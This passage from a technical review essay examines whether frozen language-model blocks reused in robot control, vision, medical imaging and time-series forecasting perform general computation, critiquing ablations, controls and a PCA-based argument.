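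The 60.2% average comes from three seeds with very different results. Two peaked at 96% and 88%, and the third reached 24% and then fell to 0%. Pretrained layer 24 was more consistent but scored lower, at 42.4%.

The random version is a poor control here, as Bektursun acknowledges in the preprint. Gemma normalises queries and keys instead of dividing its attention logits by √d. In a random layer with vectors of length 168, this gives logits with a standard deviation of about √168, or 13, so the softmax puts nearly all of each token's attention on a single arbitrary token. A random layer with GPT-2's scaling also failed, with 0% success, but Bektursun ran it only once.

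Bektursun then removed heads from one of the successful systems and tested each version on the same 30 attempts.

| Head removed from layer 26 | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| L26.28, named for copying | 10.0% |
| L26.5, control with a low copying score | 46.7% |
| L26.18, the most damaging | 3.3% |
| Average over all 32 heads | 37.4% |

Removing head L26.28 reduces success 3.2 times as much as removing the control head, but removing the control does less damage than removing most heads (it ranks 23rd of 32). Compared with the average head, the ratio is only 2.1, and three other heads do more damage than L26.28 when removed. Compared with the three heads whose output weights are closest in size to L26.28's, the ratio is 1.2, so L26.28 may matter partly because its output is large.

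Within layer 26, removing heads with higher copying scores did less damage, with a rank correlation of 0.37. Bektursun accepts that this is the opposite of what we would expect if copying explained the heads' importance on this task.

When Bektursun retrained the system with five seeds, L26.28 was more damaging than the control every time, but the average ratio fell to 1.82, with a range of 1.17 to 3.20. The reported p-value of 0.039 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.078.

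A more basic problem is that the preprint does not explain how the robot's state becomes a sequence of tokens. If each state were a single token, every head would put all its attention on that token. Removing a head would then show that its value and output weights were useful, but not whether the head did any copying or matching.

### What the four heads do not explain

Several tests that Bektursun reports weaken the idea considerably. Keeping only the four named heads and switching off the other 188 left the error at 0.48 to 0.50 on all four bit tasks, no better than keeping four random heads. Removing only the four named heads raised the error to between 0.43 and 0.47 on copying, addition and Rule 90, which is close to chance, but Bektursun does not compare this with removing four random heads.

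On the recall task, removing all four heads raised the error only from 0.05 to 0.07, although removing L27.2 alone had raised it by 0.097 in an earlier model. Bektursun concludes that a retrained interface can solve the task through other heads. The list of critical heads found in one trained model may therefore not hold for the next, even though both use the same frozen weights.

In an activation patching test, Bektursun saved a head's output while the model processed one bit string and inserted it while the model processed another. If the head carried the bits, the answer should have moved towards the first string, but agreement with that string stayed at 50 to 52%, which is chance.

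On the copying task, replacing the output of L26.28 or L27.28 with its output from a different string left accuracy at 78%, although zeroing either head had raised the error by more than 0.2. Both heads may contribute something that is the same for every string, such as a constant that later layers depend on, in which case they are not copying bits. Or the model in this test may have relied on other heads. L27.2 is the only named head for which such a swap had a clear effect. On the recall task, it cut accuracy from 94% to 56%, while swapping the output of a control head made no difference.

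Two other robot tasks can be done without the named heads. In one, an arm manipulates several objects, and a system with layer 24 alone reached 97.3%. With random weights in that layer, it reached 86.9% even with the faulty attention scaling, so the gap is much smaller than on the cube task.

The other is a walking task, where frozen Gemma layers scored 76.2 and an ordinary Decision Transformer scored 74.0. Layer 24 did better by itself than layer 26 or 27. Removing any of the named heads lowered the score by 6 to 25 points, and removing either of two control heads lowered it by 20 to 25. Bektursun had predicted no difference between named and control heads, reasoning that walking relies on layer 24, which contains none of the four named heads. But Bektursun had already removed layer 24 from the model used in this test, which raised the score from 76.2 to 77.8. The lack of difference therefore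 counts against the theory.

The walking scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run. The final checkpoints of runs with the same configuration scored between 0.1 and 61.9.

Frozen Gemma failed on some tasks. On nested brackets, its error was between 0.024 and 0.036 with every readout Bektursun tried, while a small LSTM's was 0.0036. Gemma also did worse than simpler networks on the Game of Life (a two-dimensional cellular automaton), simulated time series and two other robots. Bektursun claims only that copying heads are more common among the important heads and that L26.28 matters on the cube task. Bektursun leaves open whether any head performs the same operation on text and on other data.

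### Other interventions on blocks and heads

Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, put one whole block of GPT-2 at a time into an otherwise randomly initialized Decision Transformer, then trained all the weights to control a hopping robot. Every block except one made the model learn faster.

Takagi used one seed and gave the model only a single time step, so the model had almost nothing to retrieve from earlier tokens. In this setting, a complete GPT-2 scored 83.7 and a random model −0.2, though the two scored about the same on two other robots. Takagi takes this as evidence that context learned from language helps, but with so little context to use, better-conditioned weights seem at least as likely an explanation.

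Researchers have usually used ablation in vision-language models to explain how the models handle images. *V-SEAM* (2025) ranks heads by their effect on questions about properties such as colour, material and position. In InstructBLIP, whose developers kept the language model frozen while connecting it to images, a few heads rank highly for several kinds of question. This shows that the model reuses heads across visual tasks. Testing whether it also reuses them from language would require removing the same heads while the model answers similar questions about text.

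Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared text and images directly by giving three models the same task in two forms, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. They identified the heads and feed-forward units that each form depends on. On average, the two forms shared only 18% of these components, and almost none of those used to process the picture or the list itself.

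The parts that process the question or produce the answer did similar work, though, and Nikankin and colleagues could swap them between the two forms with little loss. Different heads can evidently do equivalent jobs, so a low overlap doesn't rule out a common method. These models had also trained on images, so they could have developed separate heads for pictures, while a frozen text model has to use the heads it already has.

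Some of the best evidence for inherited roles comes from a side result of Park and colleagues. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B have different image encoders and training data but started from the same language model. Of the 100 heads in each model that best attend to the right picture, 86 are the same, compared with about nine expected by chance. The 4-billion-weight versions, which share a smaller language model, have 80 in common. The language model therefore appears to largely determine which heads attend to the right picture. However, both models were trained further on images, and Park and colleagues did not establish what these heads did in the original text model.

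### What a decisive test would look like

A decisive test would start from a model known to have been trained only on text, such as GPT-2. The experimenter would choose heads by their effect on text, for example by removing one at a time and measuring how much worse the model completes repeated strings of random words. The experimenter would have to finalize this list of heads before training an interface on other data.

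Bit Memory is a good target because it requires one known operation. The experimenter would train several interfaces with tuned learning rates and remove the listed heads from each. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) removes the same number of random heads from the same layers as a comparison. Given what happened with L26.28, the random heads should also have outputs similar in size to those of the listed heads. Replacing a head's output with its average over many inputs would be better than zeroing it, because this preserves any constant that later layers depend on.

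Replacing a head's attention with an explicit rule can test which operation the head performs, whereas removing the head only shows whether it matters. In a replication published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research made an induction head attend only to the first token and to tokens that followed exact matches. This recovered about 65% of what the model lost when the head was removed, and a rule for longer matches recovered another 10%. If one matching rule could replace the same GPT-2 head on both English and bit strings, that would be strong evidence that the head performs the same operation on both.

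The last step is to transplant the listed heads into default random blocks, which leave plenty of room for improvement, then train the interface and test whether the network can now retrieve bits. Random blocks with GPT-2's statistics already solve this task, so the essential control is a second transplant with each head's weights shuffled, as Shinnick and colleagues did with whole layers. If the shuffled heads worked as well as the intact ones, the scale of the weights would be enough to explain the result. If only the intact heads worked, the matching would depend on the arrangement of weights that GPT-2 learned from text.

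## One frozen language block inside a vision model

Lu and colleagues used frozen attention for all the token mixing. In *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023) added only one frozen block, from LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of LLaMA2, to full vision models that had their own trained layers. Most of these models improved, typically by half a point to a point.

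### The design

A ViT for classification carries one extra token, the class token, through the network along with the image patches, and the classifier reads only that token at the end. Pang and colleagues placed LLaMA's last block between the ViT and the classifier, with a trained linear layer on each side:

z′ = L₂(B(L₁(z)))

Here z holds the ViT's output vectors, L₁ widens each one to LLaMA's width of 4,096, B is the frozen block, and L₂ returns the result to the original width. In a ViT-B, whose vectors have 768 numbers, the two linear layers add about 6 million trained weights to the vision model's 87 million. The frozen block has about 200 million weights.

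They also altered the block by removing the causal mask and LLaMA's rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys according to a token's place in the text. A head that attended to the previous word in text therefore loses the positional signal it relied on. The token vectors still contain the ViT's own position information, but LLaMA's query and key weights were not trained to use it. If the block reuses an operation from text, that operation is more likely to depend on content than on position.

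The ViT mixes tokens in twelve trained attention layers before they reach the frozen block. In Lu and colleagues' design, by contrast, the model could not have solved Bit XOR if its frozen attention had not mixed tokens. A useless block in the ViT might barely reduce performance, so the evidence consists of small gains and losses.

### Results by task

The table gives accuracy in percent. Point clouds are sets of points on the surface of an object, as a 3D scanner produces them.

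| Task | Vision model | Without the block | With the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | ViT-T | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| ImageNet photographs | ViT-S | 80.1 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet photographs | ViT-B | 80.6 | 81.7 |
| Actions in video | ViT-S | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| Actions in video | ViT-B | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| Scanned objects, clipped | Point-BERT | 83.1 | 83.8 |
| ModelNet40, 1,000 points | Point-BERT | 92.7 | 92.4 |
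| ModelNet40, 4,000 points | Point-BERT | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| ModelNet40, 8,000 points | Point-BERT | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| Questions about 3D scenes | SQA3D | 47.2 | 48.1 |

The block also helped on four harder variants of ImageNet, with gains of 0.7 to 3.5 points. The largest gain was on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, where ViT-B went from 23.4% to 26.9%.

Pang and colleagues attribute the two drops in accuracy on ModelNet40 to saturated scores and to a variation of about 0.2 percentage points between runs. The same variation makes the gain of 0.4 percentage points on point clouds of 8,000 points less convincing.

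In motion forecasting, a model predicts the future positions of cars and pedestrians from their past paths and the lane layout. The block reduced the error in final position from 1.23 to 1.20 metres in one system and from 1.10 to 1.08 in another. Pang and colleagues note that this improvement is smaller than on tasks about meaning. They take this as a sign that language blocks are better suited to meaning than to movement, which is in some tension with the idea that such blocks compute equally well on any sequence.

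Some of the baselines were weak. ViT-B has about four times as many weights as ViT-S, yet it was only 0.5 points better on ImageNet. The video models scored below their published results because Pang and colleagues had to use much smaller batches. They gave both versions of each model the same training, so the comparisons are fair, but a block that helps a poorly trained model may not help a well-trained one.

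### The controls

Pang and colleagues tested whether LLaMA's weights matter by trying several alternatives with ViT-S on ImageNet. An epoch is one pass through the training images, and the dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Added to ViT-S | 100 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3% | 80.1% |
| The two linear layers only | 75.5% | 80.4% |
| Frozen LLaMA block | 75.8% | 80.7% |
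| LLaMA block, trained as well | 76.8% | 78.9% |
| Random block, trained as well | – | 76.9% |

The version that adds linear layers but no language-model block achieves half of the gain. It also has a layer norm and a nonlinear function between the two linear layers, since two linear layers in a row would amount to one. The other half of the gain is 0.3 percentage points, or 150 of the 50,000 validation images.

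On other tasks, the extra layers alone made results worse. They lowered accuracy on complete scanned objects with background from 87.4% to 86.5%, while adding the frozen block as well raised it to 88.0%. In motion forecasting, the extra layers alone raised the final error from 1.10 to 1.16. The evidence that the frozen block helps is therefore stronger across all tasks together than on ImageNet alone.

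Pang and colleagues trained the random block together with the vision model, so it differs from the frozen LLaMA block both in its starting weights and in being trained. Training the LLaMA block also lowered accuracy in the long run, and its loss curves show overfitting, so the random block's poor result may mostly come from training 200 million additional weights. Comparing the two trained blocks is fairer, and the one that started from LLaMA's weights scored 2 points higher. This suggests that LLaMA's weights are a good starting point, but it doesn't show how a frozen random block would have done.

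Size seemed to matter as well. With blocks from OPT, a family of open language models from Meta, accuracy after 100 epochs was as follows:

| Source of the block | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No block | 75.3% |
| OPT, 125 million weights | 71.6% |
| OPT, 350 million | 71.6% |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 75.6% |
| OPT, 2.7 billion | 75.7% |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 76.3% |

Pang and colleagues conclude that the benefit "emerges" only in large enough language models. But training with the two smallest blocks failed at the usual learning rate, so they used a fifth of that rate for those runs, and they report no plain ViT-S trained at the lower rate. Larger language models also have wider vectors, which give the trained linear layers more weights, about five times as many with the 6.7-billion-parameter model as with the 125-million-parameter one. Lu and colleagues used a GPT-2 about the size of the smallest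 OPT, but their results don't contradict Pang and colleagues' conclusion, because they compared pretrained blocks with random ones and not with a model that had no frozen block.

The block's position also affected accuracy. Adding it at the end of the ViT raised accuracy from 75.3% to 75.8%, and adding it in the middle raised accuracy to 75.6%, but adding it at the start lowered accuracy to 72.7%. Two blocks at the end gave 77.1%. Pang and colleagues infer that language blocks work better on the processed features at the top of a vision model than on raw visual patterns. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, had fed raw patches to GPT-2 through a single linear layer.

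### The information filtering hypothesis

Pang and colleagues propose that the gains arise because the frozen block works as a filter, picking out the informative tokens and increasing their effect on the prediction. They first visualize the network's activations by subtracting the image's average vector from each token and taking the length of what remains, so a token scores high if it differs a lot from the rest. A variant applies a Fourier transform to the features and compares angles. The high-scoring tokens tend to cover the object in the photograph when the model includes the LLaMA block, but are more scattered in the plain ViT.

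Pang and colleagues examined how strongly the class token attends to each patch in the last block. In the LLaMA block, the attention weights of a few heads picked out the object, but most were noisy.

This leaves a puzzle, because the classifier reads only the class token. The final vectors of the patches never reach it and receive no gradient, so it isn't obvious why they should become informative, or how that could help. Writing xᵥ for the vector of patch v after the first linear layer and wᵥ for the attention it receives, the output for the class token is roughly

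L₂(F(A(Σ wᵥ xᵥ)))

where A stands for the remaining steps of the attention part and F for the feed-forward part. The hypothesis is that this behaves like

Σ wᵥ L₂(F(A(xᵥ)))

In the second expression, each patch passes through the block separately, and the attention weights then combine the resulting vectors. These are the same patch vectors that highlight the object. If they are larger for patches on the object, those patches contribute more to the sum even when the attention weights are uninformative. Suppose a quarter of the patches show the object and their vectors are three times as long as the others. With equal attention on all patches, the object contributes half of the total length instead of a quarter.

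The two expressions are equal only if every step after the averaging is linear, and the feed-forward part is not. Pang and colleagues present the approximation as a hypothesis and do not measure how accurate it is.

The paper measures how well the highlighted regions match the objects, using hand-drawn outlines for 50 ImageNet categories. The score is the number of tokens in both the object and the highlighted region, divided by the number in either. If an object covers 40 tokens and the highlighted region covers 50, of which 30 are on the object, the score is 30/60, or 0.5. In both ViT-S and ViT-B with the LLaMA block, the token features overlapped the objects better than the attention scores did, and generally better than the features of a plain ViT. All the scores are somewhat inflated, because the paper uses whichever of nine thresholds gave the best overlap with the true outline for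 each image.

The match was already better after the first linear layer, before the tokens enter LLaMA and the frozen block can filter them. At least part of the sharper focus must therefore come from the trained ViT, which learned different features because its gradients passed through the block. Pang and colleagues mention this benefit to earlier layers and acknowledge that the hypothesis doesn't explain how training makes the visual features work with the block.

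These results give little support to the idea that attention learns general computation from text. The hypothesis attributes the gain to the size of the token features, which the feed-forward part and the linear layers can change one token at a time, while the attention scores looked uninformative. Noisy attention maps don't prove that the attention is useless, as Wen and colleagues showed with transformers that predict brackets. Pang and colleagues did not report a direct test, which would make the frozen block's attention uniform, or let each token attend only to itself, and check whether the gain remains.

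### A stronger vision model

In *Language-Unlocked ViT (LUViT)*, Kuzucu, Naeem and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a better-trained ViT-B, and the gain disappeared. They first trained the model to reconstruct images with 75% of the patches hidden (masked auto-encoding), then to classify ImageNet images.

| Added to the stronger ViT-B | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.2% |
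| Linear layers only | 83.1% |
| Frozen LLaMA block | 83.1% |
| Linear layers with a few more weights | 83.3% |
| Random block with LoRA | 83.2% |
| LLaMA block with LoRA | 83.6% |

The frozen block made no difference here, and linear layers with the same number of trained weights did just as well. The block helped only when Kuzucu and colleagues adapted its query and value weights with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices. *MedVisionLlama (2024)*, a study of medical image segmentation, also reports that a block adapted with LoRA does better than a fully frozen one.

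The random block with LoRA is the closest thing to a frozen random control in this line of work. Its original weights stay random and fixed, and LoRA trains the same small number of extra weights as in the LLaMA version. The model performed exactly as well with this block as with no block. With LLaMA's weights it scored 0.4 points higher, a difference of about 200 validation images. Kuzucu and colleagues credit the gain to knowledge from language, but the comparison can't show whether it comes from that knowledge or from a better scale or structure of the weights.

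Their analysis of attention differs from the noisy maps of Pang and colleagues. In 83% of images, attention was more concentrated for tokens on the object than for tokens in the background, compared with 43% in the ViT without the block. The model with the block also scored higher, 85.3% against 83.2%, when the researchers replaced a picture's background with one from another class. But the attention measurements come from the twelfth block, the last of the ViT's own layers, so they show that the trained attention changed but not that LLaMA's attention selects tokens.

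*Frozen Language Models Are Gradient Coherence Rectifiers in Vision Transformers* (Bai, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the benefit to the block's effect on training alone. Each training step follows the average gradient over a batch of images. If the gradients of different images point in different directions, they partly cancel and the step achieves less. Bai and colleagues found that a frozen language block aligns these gradients more closely. Blocks whose representations resembled those of the neighbouring ViT layer tended to help more.

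A further experiment used the language block only as an extra path for gradients during training and removed it afterwards. The plain ViT still improved, so the gain can't depend on LLaMA processing the image in the finished model. This is some of the best evidence for the conditioning view, and it fits the finding that features improve before they reach the block.

### Medical images and image restoration

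Medical datasets are often small, which makes a frozen block attractive because it adds few trained weights. In *Residual-based Language Models are Free Boosters for Biomedical Imaging Tasks*, Lai, Wu and colleagues (2024) added a LLaMA-7B block, with a residual connection around it, to vision models. Across six 2D image datasets, accuracy rose on four by up to 2.75 points, stayed the same on one and fell by 0.3 points on the other. On four 3D scan datasets, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 2.9 points with all three vision models they tried.

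Linear layers without the block gave smaller gains both times Lai and colleagues tested them, and training the block gave lower accuracy than freezing it. But the test sets are small. On the adrenal gland scans, the frozen block raised accuracy from 81.5% to 83.2%, which is five more correct cases out of 298, and it beat the linear layers by four cases. They did not test a block with random weights.

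Tests on segmentation, in which a model outlines a lesion or an organ, include a partial substitute. In *Pre-Trained LLM is a Semantic-Aware and Generalizable Segmentation Booster*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2025) put one layer of LLaMA3.2-1B in the middle of convolutional networks and compared it with an identical layer that started from random weights and was trained with the rest of the network. The table gives the average overlap with the correct outline, in percent, across four 2D image datasets.

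| Layer added | U-Net | CMUNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 79.4 |
| Random start, trained | 80.2 | 79.7 |
| LLaMA start, trained | 80.6 | 80.4 |
| LLaMA, frozen | 80.6 | 80.6 |

In U-Net, a randomly initialized layer, once trained, achieves 84% of the frozen LLaMA layer's gain. Almost any attention layer lets a convolutional network compare distant parts of the image. In CMUNeXt, the random layer achieves only 22% of the gain, so LLaMA's weights clearly matter more there. Freezing LLaMA's weights makes little difference in either network.

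The gain again shrinks as the baseline improves. The strongest of the three networks Tang and colleagues tested, nnU-Net, scored 80.1 without the frozen layer and 80.2 with it. With the layer, all three score within half a point of each other, so it may mainly compensate for weaknesses that better training or design would also remove.

Repairing damaged images tests a frozen language model on details that are hard to describe in words. *LM4LV* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used all of LLaMA2-7B, frozen, and trained only two linear layers and a short sequence of task tokens. The image network that fed LLaMA was trained without text, by reconstructing images, and LLaMA output image features one at a time. After noise removal, the images had a signal-to-noise ratio of 26.8 decibels, compared with 20.0 without the language model. That difference corresponds to a squared error almost five times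 smaller.

This result is harder to explain as translation into words than captioning, because neither the inputs nor the targets were text. But the baseline only encodes and decodes the damaged image, and Zheng and colleagues describe it as a test of whether the language model is better than doing nothing. Beating that baseline doesn't show that pretraining on text was necessary.

### Language-model weights as a starting point

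A developer can also start a vision model from a whole language model's weights and then train all of them. Luo and Shen (2026) did this for image classification with GPT-2 and LLaMA3.2-1B in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, adding a new input layer for image patches.

| Model | Start | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | random | 86.0% | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-2 | text | 87.1% | 60.4% | 68.8% |
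| LLaMA3.2-1B | random | 79.7% | 49.3% | 64.0% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | text | 89.4% | 64.7% | 67.7% |

Text helped in every case, and it helped most when the larger model was trained on the small CIFAR datasets. All the ImageNet scores are far below the 80% that ordinary vision transformers reach, partly because Luo and Shen could train GPT-2 for only 150 epochs and LLaMA for only 50.

Luo and Shen also gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, which a network can only memorise. GPT-2 fitted 93.9% of these labels with its language weights, but only 34.2% when trained from random weights. Knowledge of the world doesn't help with meaningless labels, so the language weights must have made the network easier to train. This again points towards conditioning, though useful operations in the blocks could also make memorising easier. Luo and Shen then used a stage of random-label training to help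 the model move from text to images, and found that keeping some of the language layers frozen during this stage sometimes worked better than training them all.

With much more data, the advantage can turn into a disadvantage. In *Let ViT Speak*, Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained vision encoders to predict captions for a billion images. In one comparison, the encoders had the architecture of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, and started from either its language weights or random ones. The researchers then froze each encoder, connected it to another language model and averaged the scores on 14 benchmarks. The encoder that started from language weights scored 54.8, and the one that started from random weights scored 56.0.

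Nearly all of the difference comes from the seven benchmarks about documents, charts and text in images, where the averages were 39.9 and 42.3. The two encoders were about equal on general questions and captions. Fang and colleagues suggest that a model already trained on English can predict much of a caption from its earlier words, so captioning trains it less to extract detail from the picture. This result fits poorly with the translation view, since predicting captions is the kind of task where what a language model has learned about words should help most. It doesn't contradict the gains on CIFAR, because a billion captioned images may be enough to learn whatever the language weights would have supplied.

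## The dispute over time-series forecasting

Time-series data are much scarcer than captioned images. In *One Fits All*, Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2023) put the largest public collection at under 10 gigabytes. They considered this too little to pretrain a large model, so they used a frozen language model instead.

Forecasting resembles next-word prediction, since both continue a sequence from its past. Shops, hospitals and power companies all need forecasts, so a general method would have many users. Forecasting has become the largest applied test of reused language-model blocks, but the results conflict. Some researchers report that pretraining on text clearly helps, while others get equally good or better forecasts after deleting the language model.

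### Frozen GPT-2 as a forecaster

Zhou and colleagues use the first six blocks of GPT-2. Their model forecasts one series at a time, even when a dataset contains hundreds in parallel. It rescales the series' recent values to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then cuts them into patches, which are short runs of neighbouring values. A trained linear layer turns each patch into a token. Like Lu and colleagues, they train only the interface around the frozen attention and feed-forward weights. In a November 2023 follow-up, also titled *One Fits All*, Zhou and colleagues explain that the frozen version needs trained position embeddings because the distributions of time series and language differ so much.

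Unlike the output layer in the original design, this one takes the vectors of all patches at once and has separate weights for each patch. This matters for the dispute because the layer can combine information from different times by itself, whereas Lu and colleagues left all token mixing to the frozen attention.

On eight standard datasets, frozen GPT-2 had an average squared error of 0.516. PatchTST, a transformer trained from scratch on similar patches, had an average of 0.446 and was better on every dataset. With only 10% of the training data and the smallest dataset excluded, GPT-2 did better on average, with an error of 0.371 compared with 0.385 for PatchTST.

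Zhou and colleagues also removed all the blocks and kept only the trained layers around them. With 10% of the data, the average error rose from 0.371 to 0.521. With all the data, it rose from 0.516 to 0.573, but the error hardly changed on the two largest datasets, Electricity (0.167 with blocks, 0.166 without) and Traffic (0.414 with, 0.413 without).

Their summary of the controls exaggerates the benefit of freezing. They report that all models were trained on 10% of the data, but the figures for frozen GPT-2 come from training on the full data. The table adds the correct figures from elsewhere in the paper. ETTh1 and ETTh2 contain hourly readings from electricity stations.

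| Dataset | Frozen GPT-2, as printed | Frozen GPT-2, 10% of data | No blocks | All weights trained | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.237 | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.277 |
| ETTh1 | 0.427 | 0.590 | 0.874 | 0.753 | 1.326 |
| ETTh2 | 0.346 | 0.397 | 0.666 | 0.447 | 0.502 |

Frozen GPT-2 is still the best of the four on all three datasets, but its lead over the fully trained version on ETTh1 is half as large as it looked.

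Zhou and colleagues then replaced GPT-2 with BERT and with BEiT, which was pretrained on images. With 5% of the ETTh2 data, GPT-2 had an error of 0.400, BERT 0.452 and BEiT 0.459. On ETTm2, which has readings every 15 minutes, the three were nearly equal. BEiT did about as well as BERT even though it was not pretrained on text, which is hard to explain if the method works by translating time series into language. But PatchTST, trained from scratch on the same 5%, beat both BERT and BEiT on both datasets.

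### Is attention a form of principal component analysis?

Zhou and colleagues also argue that frozen blocks transfer because attention learns "non-data-dependent operations" closely related to principal component analysis (PCA), and that this makes a pretrained transformer universal. PCA finds the directions along which data vary most. Keeping only the top few directions preserves the main pattern and removes much of the noise, which would be useful for almost any series.

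Their argument starts from a simplified attention layer without a value matrix. The N tokens form the rows of a matrix X, and A is the product of the query and key matrices, so the output is softmax(XAXᵀ)X. They first bound the layer's Jacobian, which measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. The bound contains the sum

Σᵢ |xᵢ − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ|²

where Pᵢⱼ is the attention that token i pays to token j. The sum is small if each token resembles the average it receives. If the tokens are centred on zero and A is small, they approximate this average by XᵀXAxᵢ and look for the A that minimises

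Σᵢ |xᵢ − XᵀXAxᵢ|²

For an A of rank m, the solution is

A = v₁v₁ᵀ/λ₁ + … + vₘvₘᵀ/λₘ

where v₁ to vₘ are the top eigenvectors of XᵀX and λ₁ to λₘ their eigenvalues. With this A, the eigenvalues cancel and XᵀXA becomes a projection onto the m main directions of the data, which is PCA.

The last step of Zhou and colleagues' argument is sound, but the earlier ones are not. Training a language model reduces its prediction error and drives the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights towards zero. This doesn't require the attention output to react weakly to its input, though Zhou and colleagues treat the two as the same.

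The bound also fails when A is zero. Every term in it is multiplied by the size of A, so the bound equals zero. But attention then averages all tokens equally, and that average still changes when a token changes. Minimising the bound as printed would favour uniform attention over PCA.

The approximation also leaves out a factor of 1/N. When the logits are small, each token gets a weight of about (1 + logit)/N, so the average is XᵀXAxᵢ/N. To compensate, A has to be N times larger. The logit of a token with itself then averages m, which is at least 1, so the solution violates the assumption that A is small.

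Even if the derivation held, it would not establish universality, because the directions v₁ to vₘ depend on the data. A head that learned them from English would hold the main directions of English token vectors, and freezing the head would apply them to electricity readings. The trained input layer could align the new data with these directions, but the operation would then depend on the input layer as much as on the head.

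The experimental evidence that attention acts like PCA is indirect. In the pretrained model, the cosine similarity between the tokens of a series rises above 0.9 in the last layer, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 in a model with random weights. Zhou and colleagues replaced attention with PCA and saw the same rise. But plain averaging also makes tokens more alike, so the rise isn't specific to PCA. It also isn't clearly a benefit, since Dong and colleagues blamed growing similarity for the failures of deep transformers with random weights.

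Zhou and colleagues say their analysis of universality is at an early stage, and their appendix sketches a different explanation based on induction heads, which would suit a series with a daily or weekly cycle. This explanation fits the idea of content-independent computation much better than PCA does, but it remains a hypothesis taken from research on text.

### Removing the language model

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested One Fits All, Time-LLM and CALF on 13 datasets. Time-LLM uses a trained attention layer to express each patch in terms of a small set of vectors derived from LLaMA's word embeddings. Frozen LLaMA processes the result along with a description of the series' statistics, and a linear layer produces the forecast. CALF also aligns series with word embeddings, but adapts GPT-2 with LoRA.

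Tan and colleagues removed the language model from each system, or replaced it with either one attention layer or one transformer block. The replacements started from random weights and were trained with the rest of the system. They measured absolute and squared error on 13 datasets, which gives 26 comparisons per system.

| System | Comparisons in which a simpler version won | Training time on Weather | Time for simpler versions |
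|---|---|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 26 of 26 | 3,003 minutes | about 2 minutes |
| CALF | 22 of 26 | 12 minutes | about 2 minutes |
| One Fits All | 19 of 26 | 152 minutes | 16 to 24 minutes |

These counts are biased towards the simpler versions, because each one compares the language model with whichever of the three alternatives had the lowest test error. Compared only with the version without GPT-2, One Fits All wins 11 times, loses 13 times and ties twice. This is much closer than 19 of 26, but it still shows little benefit from the extra computation.

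The perfect score against Time-LLM also depends on Tan and colleagues' rerun, which used the original code and settings but got higher errors than the Time-LLM paper had reported. On six of the eight datasets with published results, the published squared error is lower than the best simpler version's. On Illness, which tracks influenza cases, the published error is 1.435, compared with 2.017 in the rerun and 1.789 for the best simpler version.

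One Fits All's large output layer largely explains why removing GPT-2 does so little harm. On ETTh1, the forecaster without GPT-2 still has about 3 million weights, nearly thirty times as many as the whole interface Lu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Doing well on these benchmarks therefore doesn't require much from the blocks. GPT-2 might be able to do general computation, but a linear layer with access to every patch doesn't need it.

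Tan and colleagues tested random weights only with CALF, on eight datasets. In a ranking of all versions, the trained random model came first 8 times and the adapted pretrained model 3 times. They conclude from this that pretraining on language is unnecessary. Compared directly, the two models were nearly even, with 9 wins for random weights and 7 for pretrained ones. When the language model stayed frozen, pretrained weights won 14 of 16 comparisons, though never by much more than 3%. This comparison is the closest to Lu and colleagues' control, and it shows a small but fairly consistent benefit from pretraining.

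The researchers also shuffled the input, reasoning that this should reduce accuracy more in a model that captures order well. On ETTh1, complete shuffling raised the error of One Fits All by 62%, and that of its three simpler versions by 58% to 69%. On Illness, Time-LLM's error rose by 99%, compared with 73% to 77% for its simpler versions, so the language model did seem to depend more on order there. The test is weak evidence about what the blocks can do, because the output layer treats each position differently and is sensitive to order even without them.

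The language models did not clearly improve forecasts even when only 10% of the training data was used. Time-LLM did better than the version without LLaMA in 7 of 14 comparisons, worse in 6 and the same in one, and CALF did worse than one of its simpler versions in 12 of 14. But Tan and colleagues did not repeat this test with One Fits All, for which Zhou and colleagues had found a large advantage with little data.

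### Training on many datasets

Tan and colleagues trained each model on one dataset and then had it forecast later values from the same dataset. In several replies, researchers argue that language pretraining becomes useful with more varied data.

Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025), in *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, trained T5 models on LOTSA, a large mixture of time-series datasets. They trained all the weights, so their study is about language weights as a starting point, not frozen blocks. Over three seeds, models that started from language weights kept improving after randomly initialized ones had levelled off. This happened with three model sizes and three ways of turning values into tokens.

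Riachi and colleagues conclude that no amount of further training would close the gap. A finite training run can't show that, and a model can also level off early because of an unsuitable learning rate. They also started from Flan-T5, a version of T5 with extra training in following instructions. Flan-T5 is better than T5 at language tasks, but it was worse at forecasting throughout training, and for the first 6 million tokens it was worse even than random weights. This suggests that whatever helps with forecasting doesn't simply increase with language skill.

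Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with over 8 billion observations, in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*. They trained forecasting models built on GPT-2 on 55 datasets together and held out seven others to test them on unfamiliar data. In one version, GPT-2 is frozen and a trained layer maps the series onto word embeddings, as in Time-LLM, while in the other GPT-2 is trained as well. Training on many datasets beat training on one in more than 70% of tests on familiar data.

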